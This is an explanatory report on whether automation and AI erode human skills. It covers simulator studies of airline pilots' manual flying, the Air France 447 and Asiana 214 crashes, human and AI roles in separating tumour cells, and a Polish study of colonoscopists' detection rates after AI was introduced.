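Whether pilots flew short-haul or long-haul predicted their accuracy better than anything else, and the long-haul pilots did worse. Rank and age had only small effects. The short-haul captains had trained about six years earlier than the long-haul first officers, which should have put them at a disadvantage if skill simply faded with time since flight school. Haslbeck and Hoermann concluded that recent practice matters more than total experience or time since training.

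The long-haul pilots' errors were about twice as large, but still small. Cockpit displays mark distance from the beams in "dots", and the licensing standard allows one dot. Between 1,000 and 270 feet, short-haul pilots were typically 0.12 to 0.15 dots off the localizer, and long-haul pilots 0.24 to 0.28. More of the long-haul pilots tolerated a small, steady error, which takes less effort than correcting constantly. This doesn't explain the whole gap, because even among the pilots who corrected constantly, those from the long-haul fleet had twice the localizer error.

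Averages can hide a few bad approaches. *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) examined the largest error each pilot made. Seven of 27 long-haul captains went outside the licensing limits at some point, compared with two of 30 short-haul first officers. If the two groups were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 7 per cent of the time. Most of these 57 pilots also seem to have been in the bigger study, so the result adds detail but does not independently confirm that study's findings.

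The main weakness of all this work is that the two groups of pilots fly different aircraft. The A340 is more than four times as heavy as the A320 and lands faster. Airbus designed the two to handle alike, and the same licensing limits apply to both, but an equally skilled pilot might hold the A320 more steadily. Long-haul pilots also differ from short-haul pilots in age and career. A stronger test would take pilots of one aircraft type and vary only how much they practise.

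### Recent practice or a career of it?

Ebbatson came closer to that test in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* (2009), a study of 66 pilots who flew the Boeing 737 for one British low-cost airline. They had just passed their annual licence check. In the simulator they flew an approach with one engine shut down, a crosswind, and no autopilot, flight director or automatic throttle. Cloud hid the runway, so they had to climb away on the remaining engine. An examiner judged that 78 per cent flew to the standard the airline wanted and that the other 22 per cent were safe but weak. A second examiner rated 16 of the flights separately and disagreed with the first about only one.

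Ebbatson asked each pilot how many approaches they had flown largely by hand in the past month, and calculated their career hours in older aircraft with little automation. Total flying hours did not predict performance. Pilots who had flown more of these approaches in the past month held their speed more steadily on the approach (a correlation of −0.44 between recent practice and speed variation, after allowing for total hours). That would account for about a fifth of the differences between pilots in speed variation. Career hours in older aircraft had no detectable link with how accurately the aircraft flew.

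This is the usual evidence that recent practice matters more than experience, but it is weaker than it looks. Ebbatson used more than 70 measures of flying, most of which described how the pilot moved the controls. Recent practice was significantly linked to 12 of them and career practice to six, but chance alone would produce about four links for each. The published probabilities also imply that Ebbatson used a more lenient, one-sided test for recent practice than for career practice. With the stricter test for both, only five of the 12 links with recent practice remain, along with all six for career practice.

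The link with speed does survive, and it is the strongest of the 12. It also matters for safety, because poor speed control is a common factor in accidents that investigators attribute to manual flying. Recent practice probably helps pilots control their speed, though part of the link may exist because pilots who are good at flying by hand choose to do it more often. It is much less certain that recent practice matters more than long experience for flying in general.

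### Why the results are hard to combine

These papers seem to contradict each other. Haslbeck and Hoermann's subtitle says that automation "erodes" fine steering skills, while Casner and colleagues found steering largely intact. Much of the disagreement comes from what they counted as an error. A pilot who was 0.28 dots off the localizer would look much less precise than one who was 0.12 dots off, but Casner and colleagues would have recorded no error for either. Both findings can be true if long-haul pilots have become less precise but still stay well inside the limits on most approaches.

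The studies also tested different tasks. Haslbeck and Hoermann's pilots followed a beam to a runway, which airline pilots do regularly, though seldom without guidance. Ebbatson made the approach harder by shutting down an engine. Only Casner and colleagues tested navigation and faulty instruments in any detail, and they had the fewest pilots. The claim that pilots' thinking skills fade faster than their steering therefore depends heavily on one small study of airline pilots and older research on people who had stopped flying.

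All of these pilots flew the tests in 2013 or earlier. American regulators have since encouraged airlines to allow more manual flying, and cockpits and training have changed. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* describes an international survey that indicates continuing concern, but a survey of concern cannot show whether today's pilots would do better or worse in the same simulators.

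### Air France 447

On the night of 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The Airbus A330 was on autopilot at about 35,000 feet, and the captain had left two co-pilots in charge while he rested. The BEA, the French accident investigation agency, published its final report in 2012 after salvage teams recovered the flight recorders from the bottom of the Atlantic.

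At 2:10:05, ice crystals probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The speed readings became inconsistent, and the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic throttle. The flight controls also switched to a mode without the usual stall protection. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift. The pilot has to lower the nose to recover.

The co-pilot at the controls moved the stick rapidly from side to side and raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds. An aircraft cruising at that height has little speed to spare, and the climb soon used it up. His colleague noticed the climb and told him several times to descend. He lowered the nose, but not enough to stop climbing.

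Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, a stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. Neither pilot mentioned it. The pilot at the controls applied full thrust and kept raising the nose. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet, stalled, and began to fall at around 10,000 feet a minute. The captain returned to the cockpit about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, and he didn't recognise the stall either. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection, killing everyone on board.

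The automation had started the emergency by handing over control without warning, then made it harder to understand. Another alert sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds and may have kept the crew from registering the stall warning. The flight director disappeared and then came back, at times guiding the pilot to raise the nose. When the speed readings became invalid, the stall warning stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled. When the co-pilot finally pushed the nose down, the readings became valid and the warning started again, so the correct action seemed to make matters worse. The BEA thought he might have believed the aircraft was flying too fast.

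The BEA lists the inappropriate control movements among the causes, along with the crew's failure to connect the lost speed readings with the right procedure and their failure to recognise the stall. FlightGlobal quotes the agency as attributing the excessive inputs to startle and "emotional shock", made worse by a lack of training in high-altitude handling. Occupational Health & Safety's *AF 447 Final Report Highlights Pilots' Training* (2012) reports that the co-pilots had never been trained to fly by hand at high altitude.

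The crash is therefore poor evidence that practised pilots had lost their skills. Nobody had taught the co-pilots to fly an airliner by hand at high altitude, and they had not learned it at work because the autopilot flies nearly all of every cruise, so their case is closer to never-skilling than to deskilling. They had also made few recent landings. The one who was not steering had made two in the previous 30 days, about the same as Haslbeck and Hoermann's long-haul pilots, but practice at landing would not have taught him much about handling an airliner at 35,000 feet.

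Better hand flying might have prevented the stall in the first minute. After that, the crew's main problem was not knowing what was happening. The pilots in Casner and colleagues' study also faced false airspeed readings, and 14 of the 16 lowered the nose when the stick shaker first went off. They knew they were being tested in a simulator, which must have reduced the shock, but their response suggests that the Flight 447 crew's reaction was not typical of airline pilots.

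### Asiana 214

The Asiana crash at San Francisco in July 2013 happened in clear weather, with the runway in view and nothing wrong with the aircraft. The pilot flying the Boeing 777 had an instructor beside him, and a third pilot was observing. They were making a visual approach without a glideslope to guide them.

According to the NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, air traffic control asked the crew to hold 180 knots until five miles from the runway. The crew handled the descent badly and ended up too high. To get down faster, the pilot selected an autopilot mode that would take the aircraft to the altitude he had set, but that altitude was above the aircraft, so it began to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the automatic throttle into a mode called "hold", in which it no longer controlled the speed, and none of the three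 pilots noticed.

At 500 feet the speed was briefly correct but falling fast. The engines were still at idle, and the aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet a minute instead of 700. Asiana's rules required the crew to abandon the landing at that point. They recognised at about 200 feet that they were low and slow, but did not try to climb away until they were below 100 feet, when it was too late. The aircraft hit the sea wall in front of the runway, and three of the 291 passengers died.

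The NTSB blamed the crew for mismanaging the descent, switching off the automatic speed control by accident, failing to watch the speed and waiting too long to go around. It also listed contributing factors: Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had not explained the automatic systems well enough, the instructor had not supervised properly, and the crew were tired. AOPA, the American aircraft owners' association, reported that Robert Sumwalt, a board member and former airline pilot, said the pilot had expected the aircraft to do something "that it wasn't designed to do".

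Poor manual skill played a larger part in this crash than in that of Flight 447. In slides on the investigation, the NTSB described the pilot as experienced but lacking "critical flying skills". Asiana's policy was to use as much automation as possible, and its crews usually left the autopilot on until 1,000 feet. The pilot had never flown a visual approach in a 777 without a glideslope, except in the simulator, and he was anxious about it. His simulator practice had not resembled the approach he faced.

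This case fits the worry about deskilling better, because an airline's preference for automation had left an experienced pilot with little practice at an ordinary task. It still doesn't show that he had once been good at it. Asiana later added straight-in visual approaches to its training, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. More practice might have kept him from getting too high, but an hour of steering by hand would not have taught him what "hold" meant, which he also needed to know.

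### If skills are fading, why is flying so safe?

Flying became much safer as automation spread over the decades, and many people take this as proof that the concern about manual skill is misplaced. Christopher Hart, then acting chairman of the NTSB, said after the Asiana investigation that "automation has made aviation safer", though he thought this crew had relied on it too much (Military & Aerospace Electronics reported both remarks). Automation is only part of the reason flying became safer, since engines, weather radar and terrain warnings also improved, but it prevents many errors that tired or distracted people make.

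Total accidents can fall even if pilots get worse at taking over by hand, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that without automation there would be 20 fatal crashes in every 10 million flights. Automation cuts these to five, but on one flight in 100,000 it fails in a way that forces the crew to take over by hand. That makes 100 takeovers in 10 million flights. If well-practised crews fail at one takeover in 100, there is one extra crash and the total is six. If crews get out of practice and fail at five in 100, the total is ten. The out-of-practice crews are five times as likely to fail at a takeover, but there are still half as many crashes as there would be without automation.

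Researchers therefore can't tell from the number of crashes whether pilots have become worse at taking over. They would also need to know how often crews have to take over and how often they succeed, but successful takeovers attract much less attention. Ebbatson mentions one from 2008, when a computer fault pitched a cruising Qantas A330 sharply nose-down. The crew disconnected the autopilot and recovered by hand, and Australian investigators praised their flying. Studying only crashes leaves out recoveries like this one, which makes pilots look worse than they are.

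The objection is right that few people would want to give up the automation to get the old skills back, which in the example would raise the number of crashes from 10 to 20. But airlines can keep the automation and also give pilots more practice, so the more useful comparison is between 10 crashes and 6.

Practice on passenger flights has its own risks. Ebbatson describes an Airbus A321 crew who chose to fly an approach to East Midlands airport by hand because the weather was fairly good. They had not set up the flight director properly, so it did not prompt them to descend, and they went slightly too high. They turned it off and continued on basic instruments, but the pilot could not steady the aircraft and let it get too slow. It landed heavily and its tail struck the runway, causing substantial damage. British investigators concluded that the pilot's manual flying had been inadequate.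 In the invented example, better practice prevents four crashes in every 10 million flights, so practising on passenger flights would be worthwhile only if it caused fewer than four.

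## How are tumour cells separated by hand and by machine?

A blood or tissue sample from a cancer patient contains healthy cells as well as tumour cells, and in blood the healthy cells can outnumber the tumour cells by millions to one. Laboratories separate the two to count the tumour cells or test their DNA. Doctors use the number of tumour cells in the blood to help judge how an advanced cancer is likely to progress, and the number of leukaemia cells left after treatment to see how well the treatment has worked. Genetic tests, which help doctors choose a drug, need a sample in which enough of the DNA comes from the tumour.

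Healthy cells interfere with a genetic test by diluting the tumour's DNA. Suppose each tumour cell carries a mutation in one of its two copies of a gene. If 30 per cent of the cells in a sample are tumour cells, 15 per cent of the copies carry the mutation. If only 4 per cent are, 2 per cent of the copies carry it, and the test may not detect it. The patient may then not get a drug that would have helped.

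Tumour cell separation covers at least three jobs: finding rare tumour cells in blood, sorting suspected leukaemia cells from blood or bone marrow, and cutting the tumour out of a slice of tissue. People and machines divide the work differently in each.

### Finding rare tumour cells in blood

Tumours in organs such as the breast or bowel can shed cells into the bloodstream. *Cluster-based human-in-the-loop strategy for improving machine learning-based circulating tumor cell detection*, a paper from May 2025, gives their number as fewer than 10 per millilitre of blood. A millilitre also contains several million white cells and about five billion red ones.

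To find tumour cells by hand, a technician first has to remove most of the other blood cells. One way is to spin the blood on top of a dense liquid, so that the red cells sink through it while the tumour cells and some of the white cells stay above. The technician stains the remaining cells with fluorescent dyes and searches them under a microscope. *Technologies for Single-Cell Isolation* describes how an operator picks out a cell by moving a very fine glass tube next to it, sucking it in with a little of the surrounding liquid, and releasing it into a container.

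The method is simple in principle, but *Single Cell Isolation and Analysis* notes that it needs highly skilled people and can handle only a limited number of cells. According to *Separation and Analysis of Adherent and Non-Adherent Cancer Cells*, finding and picking many cells takes hours, during which their DNA and RNA can break down. However, an operator can pull clumps of tumour cells apart to study each cell separately, as *A Review of Circulating Tumour Cell Enrichment Technologies* points out.

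The best-established machine is CellSearch, the only system that American regulators have cleared for counting tumour cells in the blood of patients with metastatic cancer. *The ACCEPTance of automation* (De Meo, Siringo and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. Magnetic particles carry antibodies that attach to EpCAM, a protein on the surface of many tumour cells but not normally on blood cells. A magnet holds the cells with EpCAM while most of the rest wash away. Dyes then mark the nucleus, cytokeratin (a protein typical of these tumours) and CD45 (a protein typical of white blood cells). A microscope photographs the cells, and software selects the likely tumour cells. A trained operator looks at each picture and counts a cell as a tumour cell if it is more than 4 micrometres across, has a nucleus and cytokeratin, and lacks CD45.

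Some cancer cells lose EpCAM as they become more mobile, so the magnet misses them. The operator can't notice this error, because the missing cells never reach the microscope.

Operators also disagree about the cells they do see. *International study on inter-reader variability for circulating tumor cells in breast cancer* compared the answers of 22 readers at academic laboratories on 272 images with the consensus of eight readers at Veridex, the company that then sold CellSearch. The median academic reader agreed with the consensus on 92 per cent of the images, but the worst agreed on only 69 per cent. The median fell to 87 per cent for images from patients whose cancer had not spread and who had fewer than three tumour cells, the patients for whom one mistaken cell matters most.

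De Meo and colleagues tested whether software could replace the operator. Their program, ACCEPT, applies fixed limits to the size and brightness of each object, so it is ordinary automation rather than AI. They ran it on stored images from 67 patients with advanced bowel cancer. For 48 patients, the operators and the software agreed on whether there were any tumour cells. Only the software found tumour cells in 13 of the others, and only the operators found them in the remaining six.

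The team concluded that the software was more accurate, but the survival figures are mixed. Patients in whom the operators counted at least one tumour cell died at 2.9 times the rate of the others, compared with 2.0 times when the software did the counting. With a cut-off of three cells, the software distinguished the patients better (3.0 times, against 2.35 for the operators). The margins of error are too wide to show clearly which method was better.

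AI can take over the same final step by learning what tumour cells look like instead of applying fixed limits. *Representation learning enables robust single cell phenotyping*, published in October 2025, describes a model that learned to identify two kinds of tumour cell from only two patients' samples. On other patients' samples it scored 0.835 for one kind and 0.881 for the other, where 1 is perfect. The score combines the share of tumour cells that the model finds with the share of its identifications that are correct. The system skips the magnetic step, so it does not depend on EpCAM.

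Machines can also pick out single cells, though not always reliably. In tests for *KRAS mutation analysis of single circulating tumor cells*, a cell-picking system put a cell into 84 of 96 containers. When there were only 2 to 25 tumour cells to collect, it recovered 71 per cent on average, with a range of 39 to 100 per cent. Researchers still pick cells by hand, and the 2024 study *Mutation analysis in individual circulating tumor cells depicts intratumor heterogeneity in melanoma* used both methods.

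### Sorting suspected leukaemia cells

Leukaemia cells are blood cells, so a laboratory has to recognise them by an unusual combination of proteins. Staff add antibodies to the sample that attach to different proteins and carry dyes of different colours. A flow cytometer then sends the cells in single file past lasers and records how brightly each one glows in each colour. It can measure several thousand cells a second, according to *Automation of flow cytometry data analysis with elastic image registration* (2025).

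A cell sorter adds one more step. In the usual design, it breaks the stream into droplets, gives an electric charge to those that contain a wanted cell, and steers them into a tube. Many leukaemia tests need only a count, so the laboratory skips this step and separates the cells on a computer screen. In both cases, a person or a program has to define which cells are suspicious.

Laboratory staff call this gating. Each cell appears as a dot on a plot, with the brightness of one colour along each axis. A technologist draws a boundary around a cluster of dots, opens a new plot that shows only those cells in two other colours, and draws again. After several rounds, the cells that remain have the pattern of the disease. A boundary that is slightly too tight misses leukaemia cells, and one that is too loose includes healthy ones. If the machine is also sorting the cells, the same mistake sends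 the wrong cells to the tube.

Gating a case of acute myeloid leukaemia by hand takes at least 15 minutes and extensive training, and the results vary between operators, according to *Putting the I in AML*, a review from August 2026. *ConvexGating infers gating strategies from clusters in single cell cytometry data*, also published in 2026, reports that seven operators given the same blood samples from healthy people produced nine sets of boundaries, which differed considerably. Even at the first step, which is to discard debris and cells stuck together, two of the nine sets excluded more than the others.

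A laboratory at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota now uses AI for this work. *Clinical Validation and Post-Implementation Performance Monitoring of a Neural Network-Assisted Approach* (Seheult, Otteson and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network that looks for cancer cells that have survived treatment for chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, which usually grows slowly. The team trained it on samples from 202 patients. The network separates cells by labelling them rather than physically sorting them. It labels a million cells in about 12 seconds, and a technologist then reviews and corrects the labels.

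In a trial on 240 samples, the network and a technologist together reached the same answer as fully manual analysis in 234. They found all 129 positive samples and wrongly flagged six of the 111 negative ones. The network alone matched manual analysis in only 90 per cent of the samples. One sample contained about 419,000 cells of a different blood cancer, mantle cell lymphoma. The network labelled about 400,000 of them as normal because it had learned to recognise only chronic lymphocytic leukaemia.

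In routine use, the network cut the average analysis time from 10.5 minutes to 4.2, which saves about 158 hours a year. During the first six months the laboratory analysed 874 cases, and technologists caught 13 positive cases that the network had missed. In 12 of these the cells differed from typical chronic lymphocytic leukaemia. In the other, the network found 17 leukaemia cells, just short of the 20 that count as a positive result. The network also raised a false alarm for about four in ten negative cases. Seheult and colleagues had tuned it that way because a reviewer can easily dismiss a false alarm but would struggle to find a few missed cells among millions.

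The network may have missed more than 13 cases, because the technologists saw its labels before they decided, and nobody would have counted a case that both had missed. The laboratory therefore asks senior staff to re-examine 14 randomly chosen negative cases each month. Of the first 84, one was positive. Its cells lacked a protein called CD5, as did those in five of the 13 cases that the network had missed. This single case is only weak evidence that reviewers tend to overlook the same cells as the network.

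This safeguard depends on people who can still recognise leukaemia cells that the network has labelled as normal. Technologists used to practise drawing boundaries during the 158 hours now saved each year, though they still look at every case. Seheult and colleagues did not test whether the technologists' unaided gating has changed.

The Mayo results come from one laboratory and cover one disease, and Seheult and colleagues expect that other laboratories would have to train their own networks. Most research on AI in this field has used past cases, and few groups have tested their systems in daily practice, according to *Research advances in the adjunctive diagnosis of acute myeloid leukemia* (October 2025).

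### Cutting the tumour out of a tissue slice

After a biopsy or an operation, the laboratory preserves the tissue in formalin, sets it in wax and cuts it into slices a few thousandths of a millimetre thick. A pathologist examines a stained slice under a microscope and marks the area that contains tumour. A technician uses that slice as a guide to scrape the matching area off unstained slices with a scalpel, and the laboratory extracts the DNA.

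Machines have not replaced dissection by scalpel. Adey, Emery and colleagues reported in *A mill based instrument and software system for dissecting slide-mounted tissue* (2013) that most clinical laboratories dissected tissue by hand. Jeroch, Riedlinger and colleagues still described scraping as the most common method in *A Comparison of Two Different FFPE Tissue Dissection Methods for Routine Diagnostics* (2023).

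Jeroch and colleagues tried a machine from Roche in their Frankfurt laboratory that loosens the marked tissue with a small milling tip and sucks it up. They processed 24 samples with both the machine and a scalpel. The machine took an average of 8 minutes 20 seconds per sample, longer than scraping by hand, and cost more. The scalpel yielded more DNA in 21 samples, with an average concentration of 54 nanograms per microlitre against 19 for the machine, and the laboratory did not keep the machine.

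However, more DNA does not necessarily mean more tumour DNA. The team did not measure how much healthy tissue came off with the tumour, and a less careful cut would collect more healthy tissue as well as more tumour. The machine also used slightly more liquid, which diluted its samples.

A laser can cut much more precisely, down to a single cell, but Jeroch and colleagues write that cost and labour have kept it from wide use. *Stromal-based proteome data improve stratification of hormone receptor-positive breast cancer*, a 2026 study, shows when each tool is useful. The researchers used a scalpel to get samples with at least 30 per cent tumour cells, and a laser to isolate the supporting tissue around the tumour. Tumour cells made up only about 1.6 per cent of the laser-cut samples.

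Pathologists find it harder to judge how much of the marked area is tumour. Tests that look for many mutations at once generally need 20 to 30 per cent tumour cells, according to *Tumor Cell Proportion Assessment in Advanced Non-Squamous Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Hatanaka, Nishino and colleagues, 2025). The study compared local pathologists' estimates in Japan with those of three experts on 204 lung cancer samples. The local estimate differed from the experts' by more than 20 percentage points in 41 samples, and was too high in half of all samples. In one sample, the local pathologist estimated 80 per cent and the experts 20 per cent.

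The estimates of an AI program that counts the cells in a digital image differed from the experts' by more than 20 points in 35 of the same samples. Overall, they agreed with the experts' slightly better than the local pathologists' did, though the difference could be due to chance. The program's errors were more often underestimates, which are probably safer, because an overestimate can lead a laboratory to trust a negative result from a sample with too little tumour. Genetic testing failed in five samples. The experts and the program had put all five below 30 per cent, while local pathologists had put four of them at 30 per cent or above.

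AI can also mark the area to cut. Ghaffari Laleh, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based selection of tumor regions for genomic profiling in neuropathology*, trained a model on 250 brain tumour slides that two trainee specialists had marked quickly and roughly. On 18 new slides, the model's areas overlapped with detailed human markings by an average of 0.743, where 0 is no overlap and 1 is a perfect match. In a larger set of test slides, a neuropathologist judged that the model had highlighted mostly or only tumour in 95 per cent, but this was not an independent check because the same person had marked slides for the training set. For four more patients, the team took tissue from the areas the model chose, and the genetic classification was correct each time.

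Some laboratories combine this with laser cutting. For *Evaluation of the Nano Liquid Chromatography Coupled With Zeno TOF 7600* (2026), researchers trained a program on examples of cancer cells, and the program outlined the others. Ordinary software turned the outlines into a path for the laser, and the researchers adjusted the path by hand.

### Which steps use AI?

| Job | By hand | Ordinary automation | AI |
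|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour cells in blood | Searching under a microscope, picking cells with a glass tube | Magnetic capture, photography, counting by fixed limits | Recognising tumour cells in images |
| Leukaemia cells | Drawing boundaries on plots | Measuring cells, diverting them into a tube | Labelling cells as normal or suspicious |
| Tumour in tissue | Marking the area, scraping it off | Milling or laser cutting along a set path | Marking the area, estimating the share of tumour cells |

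In all three jobs, AI has taken over steps that involve looking at cells and judging them. Ordinary machines already do much of the physical handling, except scraping, which is still mostly done by hand. Recognising tumour cells is therefore the skill most exposed to AI. Laboratories also rely on this skill to notice when the AI is wrong, since a reviewer must be able to tell a leukaemia cell from a normal one to usefully check a neural network's labels.

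### Checking the machine with a known number of tumour cells

To measure how many tumour cells a machine loses, staff add a known number of cancer cells, usually grown in the laboratory, to blood from a healthy person and count how many come out. *Breast cancer circulating tumor cells with mesenchymal features* gives the formula:

Recovery rate = (cells recovered ÷ cells added) × 100%

The test depends on an accurate first count. In *Optimization of the Enrichment of Circulating Tumor Cells for Downstream Phenotypic Analysis*, researchers measured out a volume that should have held 100 dyed cells, counted them again under a microscope and adjusted the volume if necessary. Smaller numbers take more dexterity. In *Advances in rare cell isolation*, researchers added two, five or eight cells at a time by drawing them slowly into a pipette tip while watching through a microscope. Checking the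 machine can therefore require some of the manual skill that the machine replaced.

Recovery matters most when a sample contains very few tumour cells. Suppose a sample holds two, and the machine loses each one independently. If recovery is 80 per cent, the chance of missing both, so that the patient seems to have no tumour cells in their blood, is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent. If recovery falls to 40 per cent without anyone noticing, the chance rises to 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 per cent. No single count of zero would look suspicious, because zero is common. In De Meo and colleagues' study, operators found no tumour cells in 37 of the 67 patients.

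Patients with more tumour cells would also get misleading results. Suppose a sample holds five, and doctors treat a count of three or more as a sign of a worse outlook. The machine finds at least three of the five 94 per cent of the time at 80 per cent recovery, but only 32 per cent of the time at 40 per cent recovery.

The same figures show why a test with very few cells is not enough. If staff add five cells and pass the machine when it recovers at least three, a machine that has dropped to 40 per cent recovery will still pass about one time in three. If they add 100 cells, a good machine will recover about 80 and the faulty one about 40, and random variation will almost never make one look like the other.

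But a test with many cells can make a machine look better than it is on real samples. In *A Novel Strategy for Detection and Enumeration of Circulating Rare Cell Populations*, a device that filters blood recovered 85 per cent of added cells overall, but only 40 per cent when the researchers added just five cells. They attributed the loss to cells sticking to the tube. In *Comparative performance of different methods for circulating tumor cell enrichment*, one magnetic method recovered 44 per cent of 10,000 added cells but 9 per cent of 1,000. A laboratory probably needs large tests to detect changes in the machine and repeated small tests to learn how it performs on samples like those of its patients.

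Published recovery rates are a poor standard for comparison. *A comparative study of circulating tumor cell isolation and enumeration technologies* reports 49 per cent recovery for cells counted inside the machine and 40 per cent for cells collected from it. Another team got 80 per cent with the same machine and type of cancer cell. Part of the gap may come from how each team prepared and counted the cells. A laboratory will learn more by repeating one procedure and comparing its own results over time.

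If the added cells have plenty of EpCAM, a magnetic machine can recover most of them and still miss patients' tumour cells that have lost it. A good recovery rate also doesn't show whether the machine mistakes healthy cells for tumour cells, so staff need to run blood with no cancer cells added. In *Circulating tumor cell investigation in breast cancer patient-derived xenograft models*, researchers did this with mouse blood. Their automated system recovered 83 per cent of the added cells and found none in the blood without them.

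A neural network that labels leukaemia cells needs different checks, because it loses cells by mislabelling them. At the start of each shift, the Mayo laboratory runs a stored file through the system and confirms that the output has not changed. This check detects a broken installation but not a type of cancer that the network never learned to recognise, so the laboratory also needs its monthly reviews by senior staff.

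### What the manual skills are still for

Nobody can take over from a cell sorter the way a pilot can take over from autoland. A machine that measures 3,000 cells a second gets through a million in less than six minutes. Even if a person could classify one cell a second, the same job would take 278 hours, or about seven working weeks.

A machine still needs skilled people before and after it runs, to set the boundaries that determine which cells a sorter collects, prepare samples of known content, and recognise results that look wrong. If a capture machine broke down, a skilled technician could search a few blood samples under a microscope, but could not keep up with a busy laboratory. Many laboratories have no machine for scraping tissue, so people do all of it by hand.

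These uses need fewer people than manual separation would, but those people need good judgement, and it isn't clear how newcomers will acquire it if they never do the work by hand. Hussein, a biochemist at Dubai Medical University, argues in *Balance human intuition with machine efficiency in scientific research* (2026) that young scientists who load a machine and press start do not learn to sense when a result is off. Hussein recommends that they learn each procedure by hand first. This account of never-skilling is plausible, but it comes from an opinion piece that offers no measurements.

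### How many people still have the skills?

There appears to be no count of the people who can pick single tumour cells, gate leukaemia samples by hand or scrape tumour from a slide, and there is no good evidence that their number is falling. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues mention shortages of trained specialists as a reason to automate the marking of brain tumours but don't give a figure.

The closest thing to a count comes from the American Society for Clinical Pathology's Board of Certification, which examines and certifies specialists in cytometry, the measurement of cells. Its *2025 Highlights* reports that it had awarded 1,149 cytometry certificates through its American programme and 60 through its international one by the end of 2025. Some of the holders must have retired, and many people who gate samples every day have never taken the examination. The certificate also does not show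 whether someone can work without software.

*Certification*, an entry in the American careers database O*NET OnLine, gives a rough idea of how long the training takes. It lists more than two years of education after high school and more than two years of work experience as requirements. A laboratory that lost its last experienced person could not train a beginner to that level in a few months.

Medical laboratories in the United States have trouble finding staff in general. ASCP's *AI, Staffing Pressures, and a Shifting Workforce* (2025) cites a projection of more than 24,000 job openings a year, against about 8,800 graduates of training programmes. In the society's 2024 survey, 28.5 per cent of posts were vacant in anatomic pathology, which examines tissue, compared with 7.7 per cent in cytogenetics, which studies chromosomes (AABB's *ASCP Publishes Results of 2024 Vacancy Survey*, 2025).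 Retirement rates rose in 10 of the 17 departments surveyed, according to *The American Society for Clinical Pathology 2024 Vacancy Survey of medical laboratories* (2025). Flow cytometry had the smallest share of reported staff, as the trade publication Dark Daily noted, so a few departures could matter more there.

The number of vacancies in a laboratory does not measure how well its staff can gate without software. Employers in the survey blamed the vacancies on low salaries, too few training programmes and difficulty keeping staff. Staff shortages may also be a cause of automation rather than a result of it.

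AI had probably not caused much deskilling in American laboratories by the time of the survey. Only 17.4 per cent of respondents said their laboratory used AI, mostly in information systems, quality control and anatomic pathology, and most laboratories reported no change in staffing because of it. More laboratories may use it now. Another ASCP survey closed on 31 May 2026, according to AABB's *ASCP Extends Deadline for 2026 Vacancy Survey* (2026), but its results did not appear to be out by early December.

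## Do doctors get worse at finding disease when AI helps them?

The best evidence comes from studies of doctors who look for growths in the bowel. In a study in Poland, experienced doctors started using AI on some days. Within about three months, they were finding growths in fewer patients than before when they worked without it. Studies in Norway and Japan have not found a lasting decline. The Polish doctors may have lost skill, but they may instead have searched less carefully or seen different patients.

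Unlike the research on pilots, this work measured how the same people performed without the machine before and after they began to use it.

### The Polish study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible tube with a camera through the large bowel and searches the lining while slowly pulling the tube out. One measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of their colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

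*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience. Between 25 November and 14 December 2021, the centres introduced an AI system that analyses the camera image and draws a green box around possible growths. Because the centres were taking part in a trial, the system switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so the doctors worked with AI on some days and without it on others.

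The researchers left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the AI arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before the change and the three months after it, 1,443 in total.

| Period | Colonoscopies | With at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 226 (28.4%) |
| After AI arrived, AI off | 648 | 145 (22.4%) |
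| After AI arrived, AI on | 734 | 186 (25.3%) |

The rate at which doctors found adenomas without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After the researchers adjusted for differences between the patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been (confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). The doctors found adenomas in 145 of the 648 later patients, compared with about 184 if the rate had not changed. A comment published with the paper, quoted by Scimex, called this "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling".

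The detection rate with AI was also surprisingly low, at 25.3 per cent. Before the doctors had AI, their rate was 28.4 per cent, so they did no better with it, and possibly worse. In an earlier randomised trial, the same system increased detection by about a fifth. A similar gain here would have raised the rate to about 34 per cent.

### Patients, workload and chance

The main weakness is that the researchers compared patients from two periods, and patients were not randomly assigned to a period. Switching the AI on and off by date helps make the later patients with AI comparable to the later patients without it, but doesn't make either group comparable to the earlier patients. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that it is unclear from the paper whether all the later patients without AI were randomised to that group.

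The later patients were slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, which matters because the doctors found adenomas in 36 per cent of patients aged 60 or over and only 15 per cent of younger ones. But more of the later patients were men, who have more adenomas. Adjusting for age and sex hardly changed the result, though the adjustment divided patients into only two age groups. The researchers also did not know why 37 per cent of the patients had come for a colonoscopy.

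Poland also suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the second period. This let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and those patients may, for reasons nobody recorded, have been less likely to have adenomas.

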